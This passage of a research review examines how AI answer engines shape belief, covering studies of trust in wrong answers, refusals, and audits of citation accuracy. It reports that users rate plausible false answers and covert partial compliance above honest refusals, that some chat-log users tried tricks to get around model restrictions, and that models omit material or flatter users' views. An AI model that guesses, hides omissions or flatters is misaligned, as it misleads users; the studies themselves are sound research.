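People followed a wrong answer as readily as a right one, as critics of single answers had predicted. The experiment is a narrow test of their view, since the participants had no strong feelings about cargo space and nothing to lose by choosing badly. GPT-3.5 was also answering without links to sources, and current systems would probably answer correctly about the 4Runner. Better models make such errors rarer, but they don't make people more likely to notice the errors that remain, and may make them less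 likely to notice if Epstein is right about how daily experience builds trust.

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues added a visible warning, highlighting measurements in red when the model had given them a low probability. Accuracy on the difficult pair was 26% without highlighting, 53% with it, and 58% when they also marked high-confidence figures in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw the red figure and asked again. Li and Aral had found that similar colours reduced trust in AI search results, but in this experiment some distrust was useful.

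### Narrower questions

Searching with a chatbot may also change what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied *selective exposure*, the tendency to seek information that agrees with what one already believes. They assigned each of 115 people to research one of three disputed subjects: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief. Participants used a conventional search page, a chatbot, or a chatbot that gave references. They made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

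All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each subject, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. People who used a chatbot asked questions that leaned more towards their own side. Because the documents were the same, this was probably caused by how people use a chatbot rather than by a slant in its sources.

Part of the difference may come from the form of the queries. A person who types "student loan forgiveness" into a search box reveals no opinion, while a person who writes a full sentence to a chatbot has more opportunity to express one. This could make chatbot users look more biased than they are. The slant in a question still matters if the system follows it, as Venkit and colleagues saw when an answer about zoos supported the view that the question implied.

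In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion that either matched or opposed the participant's. Participants asked even more one-sided questions when the chatbot's opinion matched theirs. This could create a loop in which a slanted question gets an agreeable answer, which encourages another slanted question. A ranked list of search results is less prone to this because some of the titles will usually contradict the user's view.

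Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that chatbots can broaden people's searches instead. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ordinary browsing and found that language model use was associated with individuals exploring more of the web. This does not directly contradict the laboratory results, because someone can visit a wider range of websites and still ask one-sided questions about health care. People who take up chatbots may also be more curious to begin with.

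### Shallower knowledge

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested how well people could explain a subject to someone else. True-or-false tests are a poor guide to this ability because they measure whether people recognise a fact. Across seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary search results, then wrote advice about it for a friend.

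People who used AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged this from participants' own reports, ratings by human judges and software that extracts information from text. The AI group wrote less informative advice. In some experiments, both groups received identical facts and the gap remained, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

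Melumad and Yun think the cause is effort. Searchers have to choose links, compare pages and put the pieces together, which helps them understand and remember. Yun told New Mexico State University's newsroom that language models "collapse that effort into a single summary". An earlier paper, *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, similarly found that people who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental strain than people who used a search engine, but engaged with the material in less depth.

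People apparently learn less deeply from AI answers than from web search, even when the answers include links. In one experiment described in Leogrande's *The Impact of Large Language Models vs Web Searches on Learning*, a customised version of GPT supplied web links with its answers. Participants showed little interest in the sources once they had read the summary, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of Google users.

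Brief advice may partly reflect lower motivation, since people who put less effort into learning about a topic might also put less into writing about it. But the effects of low motivation and shallow knowledge on public belief are hard to separate. Someone who remembers only a short summary has fewer reasons of her own to weigh against the next argument she hears. That could make her views on fluoride easier to change later, but none of these experiments tested this.

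### Ordinary search can mislead too

Evidence that chatbots do as well as web search is reassuring only if web search does well. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to look up a suspicious story online. They showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers judge the same articles. They encouraged some participants to search online before deciding whether a story was true.

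Searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In the first four experiments, the share who rated a false article as true rose by 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 18% to 22%. The effect held for stories about Covid-19, a topic with plenty of reliable reporting, and when people searched three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checks could have appeared.

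In the second experiment, each participant judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false story false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false.

For the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record the Google results of people who searched. The effect was concentrated among people whose results came from low-quality sources. They explain this with *data voids*, subjects on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. A false story often uses distinctive phrases, and people who search for those phrases will mostly find other sites that repeat the story, which then look like independent confirmation.

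These effects are small, with *d* between 0.12 and 0.15, and they concern the kind of story most likely to mislead people who search. But search can also help people recognize false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found false videos less credible after looking for information online. Searching may have helped in this case because reliable pages were easy to find.

In a data void, an answer engine could do better than a ranked list if it told users that all its sources repeat one dubious report, or worse if it merged those sources into a single confident paragraph that hid how poor they were. The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience* reports a very small early test in which people checking a news story scored 5.83 with ChatGPT and 8.37 with Google. The result depended on how they worded the request, and ChatGPT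 has changed a great deal since. Repeating the experiments of Aslett and colleagues with current answer engines would be far more informative.

The baseline is also changing, because a person assigned to "ordinary search" today may read one of Google's AI Overviews. Researchers have to hide those summaries to get a clean comparison, but few people use Google without them.

### Learning through conversation

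Unlike a page of search results, a chatbot lets people ask for further explanation. Some of the best results come from chatbots that researchers designed for this purpose. Before ChatGPT was released, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, added a chatbot to a voting advice application, a website that matches people to parties by asking their views on policy. Among 229 people, those who could ask the chatbot about unfamiliar terms answered more factual questions correctly than those who used the standard version.

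In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a newer voting advice chatbot, built on a language model, also reported that they understood politics better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used one. Practice may help, or enthusiasts may give higher ratings.

In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 political conversations between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India to find out what makes such conversations useful. They had instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor that helps people weigh evidence without giving them the final answer. More explanation from the chatbot was associated with larger gains in knowledge only to the extent that it got users to reflect, which the researchers measured from words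 that signal reasoning, doubt or insight. Explanations raised users' confidence more directly, even when users showed little sign of reflection.

That last result is a concern because people whose confidence grows without thought may become more confident than their knowledge justifies. But the study did not assign participants to think harder, and people who reason aloud may learn more from any source. The study also had no search group, and it tested a tutor that withholds answers, which is almost the opposite of an answer engine.

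*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a more general problem. When researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot, they can measure the effect of the assignment but not of what the chatbot said, because each user helps write the conversation. A therapist and an internet troll, for example, will have very different exchanges with the same system. In a comparison with search, the average result combines everything people chose to ask, so it is only weak evidence of the effect of any particular answer.

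### How knowledge can be equal while attitudes move

People can know the same facts and still reach different conclusions, because a conclusion also depends on how much weight each fact gets. Suppose a resident's support for fluoridation, *A*, depends on her beliefs about teeth, *T*, and about consent, *C*:

$$A = w \times T + (1 - w) \times C$$

Here *w* is the weight she gives to teeth. Suppose the dental benefits count for +40 and the lack of consent for −40. An answer that opens with tooth decay might lead her to set *w* at 0.6, which makes *A* +8, and she votes yes. An answer that opens with consent might lead her to set it at 0.4, which makes *A* −8, and she votes no. Both answers contain the same facts, and she would score the same on a factual test after either.

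The choice of which facts to include can have a similar effect. If one answer teaches three true facts in favour of fluoridation and another teaches three true facts against it, readers of each will score three out of six on a test of all the facts. In the history experiment by Shu and colleagues, all the accounts were accurate, yet readers of different accounts formed different opinions. A trial that measured only factual knowledge could have missed those shifts.

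The British trial measured policy views as well as knowledge. Researching the topics moved participants towards progressive positions whichever tool they used, and the shift was nearly as large as the gain in knowledge (0.23 compared with 0.26). Accurate information on these four topics may tend to support progressive policies, or the material people found may have leaned that way. The participants may also have been more receptive to progressive arguments, since 32% were Labour voters and 13% were Conservatives.

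Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that chatbots moved people further left than search did, but the interval around the estimated difference is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. A comparison with search also can't detect a slant that both tools share. Some shared slant is likely, because language models learn from much of the same web that search engines index.

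## What refusals do to the people who receive them

In the experiments so far, the AI system nearly always answered. Deployed systems sometimes decline, and a company's decision to have them decline could also affect beliefs. Researchers have mostly studied whether refusals annoy people, by measuring satisfaction, votes between rival replies and whether users keep writing. There appears to be no published experiment on what people come to believe about a question after an answer engine refuses to answer it.

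### False answers satisfied people more than refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on refusals, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026 they showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately false, and some were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question."

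Participants saw zero, two, or four refusals. Some participants also saw a reason for each refusal, which was that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every condition, half of the answers the system did give were false.

People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The results imply an average of about 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones, while refusals without a reason scored 1.2. Participants did notice that the false answers were worse, rating them 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones on another five-point scale.

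This doesn't mean people would knowingly choose a falsehood over a refusal. The averages imply that participants rated false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so many must have thought the answers were at least partly right. They also rated each reply separately and never had to choose between a false answer and a refusal to answer the same question.

Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 with two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 with four, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the best-received refusals scored about a point below the false answers.

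Nahar and colleagues found no sign that declining some questions makes an engine seem more careful and its other answers more trustworthy. Participants rated the remaining answers as no more accurate, and the AI as no more confident in them, than when it never refused. But participants may have judged correctly, because half of the answers were false however often the system declined. The experiment can't rule out that an engine would earn more trust over time if it declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

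Refusals did not measurably lower people's opinion of the system as a whole, either. Average satisfaction was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals, which is almost exactly the drop that two low scores among 18 would produce by themselves:

$$\frac{16 \times 3.38 + 2 \times 1.91}{18} \approx 3.22$$

The exception was people with a high *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than those that did refuse. They were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones.

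These results matter because many companies train their systems on people's ratings of replies. If raters prefer a plausible guess to an honest refusal, this training will encourage guessing.

The results may not carry over to politics. Nahar and colleagues left out polarising subjects, including politics and religion, yet Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes. People may think a system is incompetent if it can't answer a question about biology, but suspect it of hiding something if it won't discuss a candidate. Nahar and colleagues also didn't ask participants after a refusal what they thought the right answer was, so the experiment measures reactions to the reply, not beliefs about the subject.

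### The best-liked refusals hide what is missing

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested brief, factual, opinionated and diverting denials of requests that the model was unable to fulfil or that its maker's policy ruled out. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

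*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models' replies to the same request is better. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, lost 33% and tied in the rest. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, or 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

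Replies that raised an ethical concern but attempted the task anyway won 38% of the time, which suggests that users minded going without an answer more than they minded a note of caution. They were also more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with what they had asked. But these users could usually read another model's answer beside the refusal, so their votes don't show what they would have done if they had received only the refusal.

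*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 Americans. Participants received requests, each with a motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a light-hearted book or to find material that could offend people. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, and the motive they were assigned hardly affected their ratings. Among the refusals, they preferred what the researchers call *partial compliance*, a deliberately vague or incomplete reply with no stated refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

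This result is worrying for public belief because partial compliance is an omission. Suppose a resident asks whether her city's water contains too much fluoride and gets two friendly paragraphs about what fluoride does. She may be satisfied and stop there. A flat refusal would annoy her, but she would know she still needed an answer. The style users like best is therefore the least likely to send them to another source.

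Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they rarely complied partially. The scoring models that developers use in training often ranked partial compliance lowest, so current training may discourage it. Training a system directly on user satisfaction could instead encourage it.

### When silence counts as evidence

A reader can draw conclusions from a refusal even though it contains no claim about the subject. Suppose the resident hears a rumour that her city hid tests showing too much fluoride in the water. She gives the rumour a 30% chance of being true and asks an answer engine, which declines to discuss it. She thinks the engine declines 60% of the time when such rumours are true, perhaps because the company wants to avoid trouble with officials, and 20% of the time when they are false.

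Out of 100 rumours like this one, she expects 30 to be true, and the engine to decline to discuss 18 of those. She expects 70 to be false, and the engine to decline to discuss 14 of those. That makes 32 refusals, of which 18 concern true rumours:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.18}{0.32} \approx 56\%$$

Her estimate has gone from 30% to 56%, although she has learned nothing about the tests. She has applied *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and her reasoning is sound if her beliefs about the engine are right. The table shows how her estimate would differ if she held other beliefs about the engine.

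| What the reader believes about the engine | Declines if true | Declines if false | Her estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids awkward truths | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| It avoids awkward truths but seldom declines | 6% | 2% | 56% |
| It avoids the whole subject | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| It avoids spreading falsehoods | 20% | 60% | 12.5% |

Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so a refusal from an engine that rarely declines can be as informative as one from an engine that often does. If the engine is equally likely to decline either way, the refusal is uninformative and her estimate should stay at 30%.

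The last row of the table shows how one refusal could push people's beliefs apart. If two neighbours both start at 30%, the one who distrusts the company would end up at 56%, and the one who thinks it screens out false rumours would end up at 12.5%. Neither could easily find out who is right, because companies don't publish how often their systems decline to discuss true and false claims.

If the resident thinks the engine avoids awkward truths, she should also find a rumour less likely as soon as the engine answers a question about it, even before she reads the answer. In the example, the engine answers questions about 68 of the 100 rumours, and only 12 of those 68, or about 18%, are true. Someone who raises her estimate after every refusal but never lowers it after an answer will come to believe too many rumours.

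Many refusals probably have little to do with whether a claim is true. A company may block a whole subject, or a filter may react to a single word. The user's phrasing can matter too. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models decline to answer on a large scale, even when they could answer correctly. Someone who takes that kind of refusal as evidence of a cover-up is mistaken.

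A stated reason could prevent the mistake. If the reply explains that the engine declines all questions about local officials, the resident knows that the refusal has no bearing on this rumour. If the reply mentions conflicting information, she learns that the sources disagree. Nahar and colleagues found no difference between their two reasons in how people rated the replies, but the reasons could still have affected belief differently.

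People may also draw weaker conclusions from silence than Bayes' rule implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player knew a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent. That player earned more if the other guessed high, so silence usually meant that the number was low. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got feedback over repeated rounds. The guessers knew what the silent player stood to gain, but people who use an answer engine have to guess at the company's motives, and might be too trusting or too suspicious.

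These effects don't arise when people don't notice that something was withheld, as with a missing AI Overview or an answer that omits material. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found that only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply. Many of the other replies left out or recast important elements, which readers had little reason to suspect.

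### Giving up, looking elsewhere or growing suspicious

A refusal's effect on someone's beliefs depends on what she does next. If she gives up, she keeps the view she started with. If she looks elsewhere, her view will depend on what she finds. She may also grow suspicious and treat the refusal itself as evidence, as the resident did with the rumour. She can easily be suspicious and search elsewhere too.

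The best evidence on whether refusals make people give up comes from real conversations. Language models write with some randomness, so the same model may decline a request in one conversation and fulfil an identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare many nearly identical requests in two large public collections of chat logs, checking whether the user sent another message. In one case, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user it refused never wrote again, and the other carried on.

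Of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, seven showed a significant drop after a refusal, of between 3 and 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and for GPT-4.1 mini the estimate was close to zero and fairly precise. Simply comparing refused and answered users would have been badly misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. For the model Koala-13b, that comparison gave a drop of 21 points, which shrank to 3 after Kireyev allowed for the content of the requests.

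Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo in one of the collections reacted differently. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated the request or pushed it further. About 17% used tricks to get around the model's restrictions, compared with 5% after the model had complied.

The study covers only requests that a safety filter scored as at least slightly risky, and the people in these logs were often enthusiasts testing the models. A resident asking about fluoride may behave differently. The logs also end when the user stops writing, so they don't show whether that person gave up or searched Google instead.

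There is slight evidence that people don't readily leave a chatbot for a search engine. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, which had only 22 participants, people typically switched from web search to the chatbot when the results disappointed them, but tended not to switch the other way. However, they were reacting to unhelpful results, not refusals.

Looking elsewhere doesn't always leave people better informed, as Aslett and colleagues found with false news stories. An engine that declines to discuss a rumour because the evidence is poor may send people to the websites that started it.

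In *Silenced by Design*, Kariema El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two publications about the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content without explaining who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material. El Touny concluded that the refusal felt "less like protection and more like censorship". The other chatbots' summaries seem to have strengthened this suspicion by showing that the task was possible and that other companies allowed it. One person's experience can't show how common this reaction is.

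Suspicion of this kind can spread beyond the original question. When DiGiuseppe and Robison strongly warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to use AI again to challenge their own opinions fell by 0.20. These small effects came from an explicit accusation. Plain refusals on neutral subjects did no comparable damage in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. A political refusal might have an effect between the two, because users would have to infer the bias themselves.

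Researchers could test all this directly by asking people how likely a claim is, randomly giving them an answer, a refusal with a reason or a refusal without one, and asking again, both immediately and after time to search. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) already logs whether participants follow a chatbot's links or search independently when its answers include signs of uncertainty. A similar experiment that added refusals and measured beliefs before and after could distinguish people who gave up from people who looked elsewhere or drew conclusions from the refusal.

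### What research on state censorship adds

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence on how missing information affects beliefs comes from China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

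Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read foreign news by paying them for quizzes whose answers appeared there. Many of these students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They became better informed about censored events, more pessimistic about China's economy and less trusting of its government. The blocked information could therefore change minds, but most students had not looked for it when they were given only access.

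A sudden block can have the opposite effect. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the Chinese government's blocking of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Millions of Instagram users got software to evade the block, which also gave them access to sites that had been out of reach for years. As a result, many who had not been especially political before joined Twitter and Facebook, and some began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

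In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that much of China's censorship works through *friction*, which makes information slower or more expensive to reach without blocking it completely. A determined reader can get past a slow page or a missing search result, but most people aren't that determined, and they may blame a bad connection. Friction also provokes less anger than an open ban because people often don't recognise it as censorship.

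By analogy, an open refusal should send more people elsewhere if it is sudden and withholds something they are used to getting. A chatbot that discussed a candidate last week but declines to today might cause a small version of the Instagram effect. A withheld AI Overview or a vague partial answer is closer to friction, because users may never realise that a company chose to limit what they see.

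The analogy has serious limits, and the Chinese evidence probably exaggerates how many people would give up after a chatbot refuses to answer. The Chinese government blocks many alternatives at once and can punish people who publish or share forbidden material, while someone refused by a chatbot can usually find another source in seconds. Chen and Yang's students also had no specific question in mind, while a person who receives a refusal has already shown some interest by asking. The two situations would be more alike for someone whose employer or school allows only one chatbot, a case that El Touny raises, or for someone who is only mildly curious and doesn't think a second search is worth the trouble.

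## Audits of accuracy, citations and choice of sources

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or altered the answers themselves, whereas audits show what deployed systems tell people. Audit results depend heavily on which queries the researchers pick, what they count as an error and what they compare the answers with. Two large audits of AI Overviews have reached opposite conclusions about the quality of Google's sources.

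### How one claim gets its score

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of AI Overviews, from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Every day their software collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 categories, including politics and pets, and entered each one into Google from a browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 returned an AI Overview. The software saved each answer and the pages it cited, typically eight.

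A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then scored the answers in two steps. It first split every answer into claims, each a single fact that makes sense by itself. For instance, a short answer about the 2026 American football draft became 13 claims about dates, places and broadcasters. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
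|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the main result, that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims.

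One answer about the Coachella music festival produced the claim that tickets for 2026 were available on AXS, a ticket seller. The model looked through the cited pages and found the festival's own site and the resale site StubHub, but no mention of AXS. It labelled the claim "omitted", so the claim counted as unsupported. (The label is confusing, because it means that the pages left something out, not that the answer did.)

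The claim about AXS may well be true, since AXS and the festival's promoter have the same parent company. "Unsupported" means only that a reader who opened every cited page would not find the statement there. Sources can also contradict each other without either being wrong. Another answer called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director, and was labeled "ambiguous" because one cited page dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. The film opened in a few cinemas in the last days of 2023 and reached Netflix in January 2024, so both dates are defensible.

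A claim counts as supported if it faithfully repeats the cited page, even if the page is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an answer's sources had little to do with how well the answer stuck to them, so better sources alone would not prevent unsupported claims.

This kind of scoring also can't detect framing. Aral and colleagues describe how an early version of Google's AI search answered the query "beneficial effects of nicotine" by listing better mood, better concentration, less appetite and less muscle tension. The answer never mentioned addiction, but it would score 100% if the cited pages contained all four effects.

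### How solid the 11% is

The 11.0% figure probably overstates how often citations were bad. The software did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which often block automated visitors. About 60% of the unsupported claims came from answers that cited at least one such page. If those pages backed all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages that change constantly also caused false alarms. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the software saved them.

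Other errors may mean the true rate is higher. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98, and both incorrect labels were too favorable to the answer. But they checked only 20 claims per label, which is weak evidence about the accuracy of "clear", the label given to 85% of all claims. They also compared 100 answers with the claims the model had extracted from them and found that it had missed about one fact in six.

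For public belief, the mix of topics in the sample matters more than any of this. More than half of the AI Overviews were about sport or entertainment. Claims were supported more often than average in answers about health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), which is reassuring, but these figures come from only 74 answers about health and 162 about politics.

An audit can also report very different numbers from the same data. Although 11.0% of claims lacked support, 58% of answers contained at least one such claim, because the average answer made about 13 of them. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, the chance that a 13-claim answer contained none would be

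$$0.89^{13} \approx 0.22$$

The unsupported claims must be concentrated in certain answers, since 42% of answers contained none. In 205 answers, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

Some of the more alarming figures in circulation come from counting whole answers rather than individual claims. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical answers by Kevin Wu and others, in which even a top system left roughly 30% of individual claims unsupported and nearly half of its responses without complete support. The 30% figure is the one to compare with Google's 11%. It is still much higher, but it comes from different questions and older systems.

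### Audits of news answers in 2024 and 2025

The best-known error rates for news come from tests of systems that companies have since replaced. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and link. Aral and colleagues report that the tools were wrong about 60% of the time, and Grok 94% of the time. In an earlier Tow Center test, ChatGPT Search was "confidently wrong" on 146 of 200 attempts.

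The Tow Center's figures measure how well the tools credited publishers. Journalists have good reason to care about that, but few people paste a quotation into a chatbot to find out who published it. The figures don't mean that 60% of what the tools told people about the news was false.

Venkit and colleagues, whose volunteers had objected to one-sided answers about zoos, also audited the 2024 versions of YouChat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Between 23% and 32% of the relevant statements were not supported by the listed sources. On debate questions, about half of the answers from YouChat and Bing Copilot presented only one side, as did 83% of Perplexity's. These figures are old but still useful, because few audits have scored balance.

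The largest news audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists put questions about current affairs to the assistants and judged the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

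- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem of any kind.
- 31% had serious problems with sourcing, such as a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

News reports usually led with the 45% figure, but the 20% figure is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer. Gemini also raised the 45% average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

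The journalists who scored the answers worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for audiences and want payment and credit from them. This may have made the journalists stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader would be, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Besides factual mistakes, the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists an over-confident tone, refusals to answer legitimate news questions, and "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording", which includes flattering the user's view.

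The EBU and BBC reported improvement since an earlier BBC-only study, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures when it called for new rules on AI in July 2026. By then the figures described products that were at least nine months old.

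### Error rates in 2026

In a newer test, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study also found that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure would include answers that got every fact right and drew on a source the evaluators disliked. As with AI Overviews, longer answers also have more chances to contain an error, so the share of individual statements that were wrong could be much smaller than 36%.

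NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly tested chatbots with false claims from the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so some of the increase may come from their answering questions they would previously have declined.

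| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither | 51% | 65% |
| False replies as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated more falsehoods, but they also gave more answers that avoided repeating them. Whether people were worse off depends on what the 31% who no longer received a refusal would have done after one, which nobody measured. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%, about half the increase in the headline figures.

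In August 2026, NewsGuard published *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a test of false claims that favour China. The 10 Western chatbots failed to debunk these claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the seven Chinese ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to respond on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The test counts refusals as failures, so the 24% is not the share of replies that spread falsehoods and isn't directly comparable with the 35% from the year before.

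### Chatbots did better than search on foreign propaganda

A chatbot error rate is little help in deciding whether people should stop using chatbots unless the alternative's error rate is also known. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a comparison, which the American broadcaster and NewsGuard made in mid-July 2026 using 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had in fact shelled it.

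The study tested six chatbots and four search engines with the 30 questions. A chatbot's reply counted as a debunk if it began by answering correctly or challenging the premise, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did none of these three things was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled". A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

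Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots debunked the propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the stories at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search pages failed to do so in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The remaining chatbot replies, nearly a fifth of the total, must therefore have been muddled.

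The scoring favored the search engines, because a results page with one accurate link passed even if nine others repeated the falsehood, and a reader might well open one of those nine. But including Russia's Yandex among the four search engines may have favored the chatbots. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots. The 300 results also cover only 15 stories, all tested in English. One or two stories that happened to suit chatbots could therefore account for much of the gap.

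The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links, but the results varied a lot by company. Google's AI Overviews appeared for all but three of the questions and usually debunked the story. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. There were only 62 summaries altogether, so Bing's probably account for much of the poor overall result. The finding therefore doesn't show that a summary on a results page is always less reliable than a chatbot.

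NPR also found that AI answers cited media that governments control or influence at largely the same rate as ordinary search results did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had reported in March 2026 that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses", a finding quoted in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). In September, Reporters Without Borders raised a similar concern about Russian outlets under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). But an answer may cite a state outlet to identify it as the origin of a false story, as ChatGPT did with a claim about a petition in Taiwan.

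The citations may still do harm. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in replies that failed than in replies that debunked the story. Those sources may have caused the failures, or they may be more common on stories that few reliable outlets have covered.

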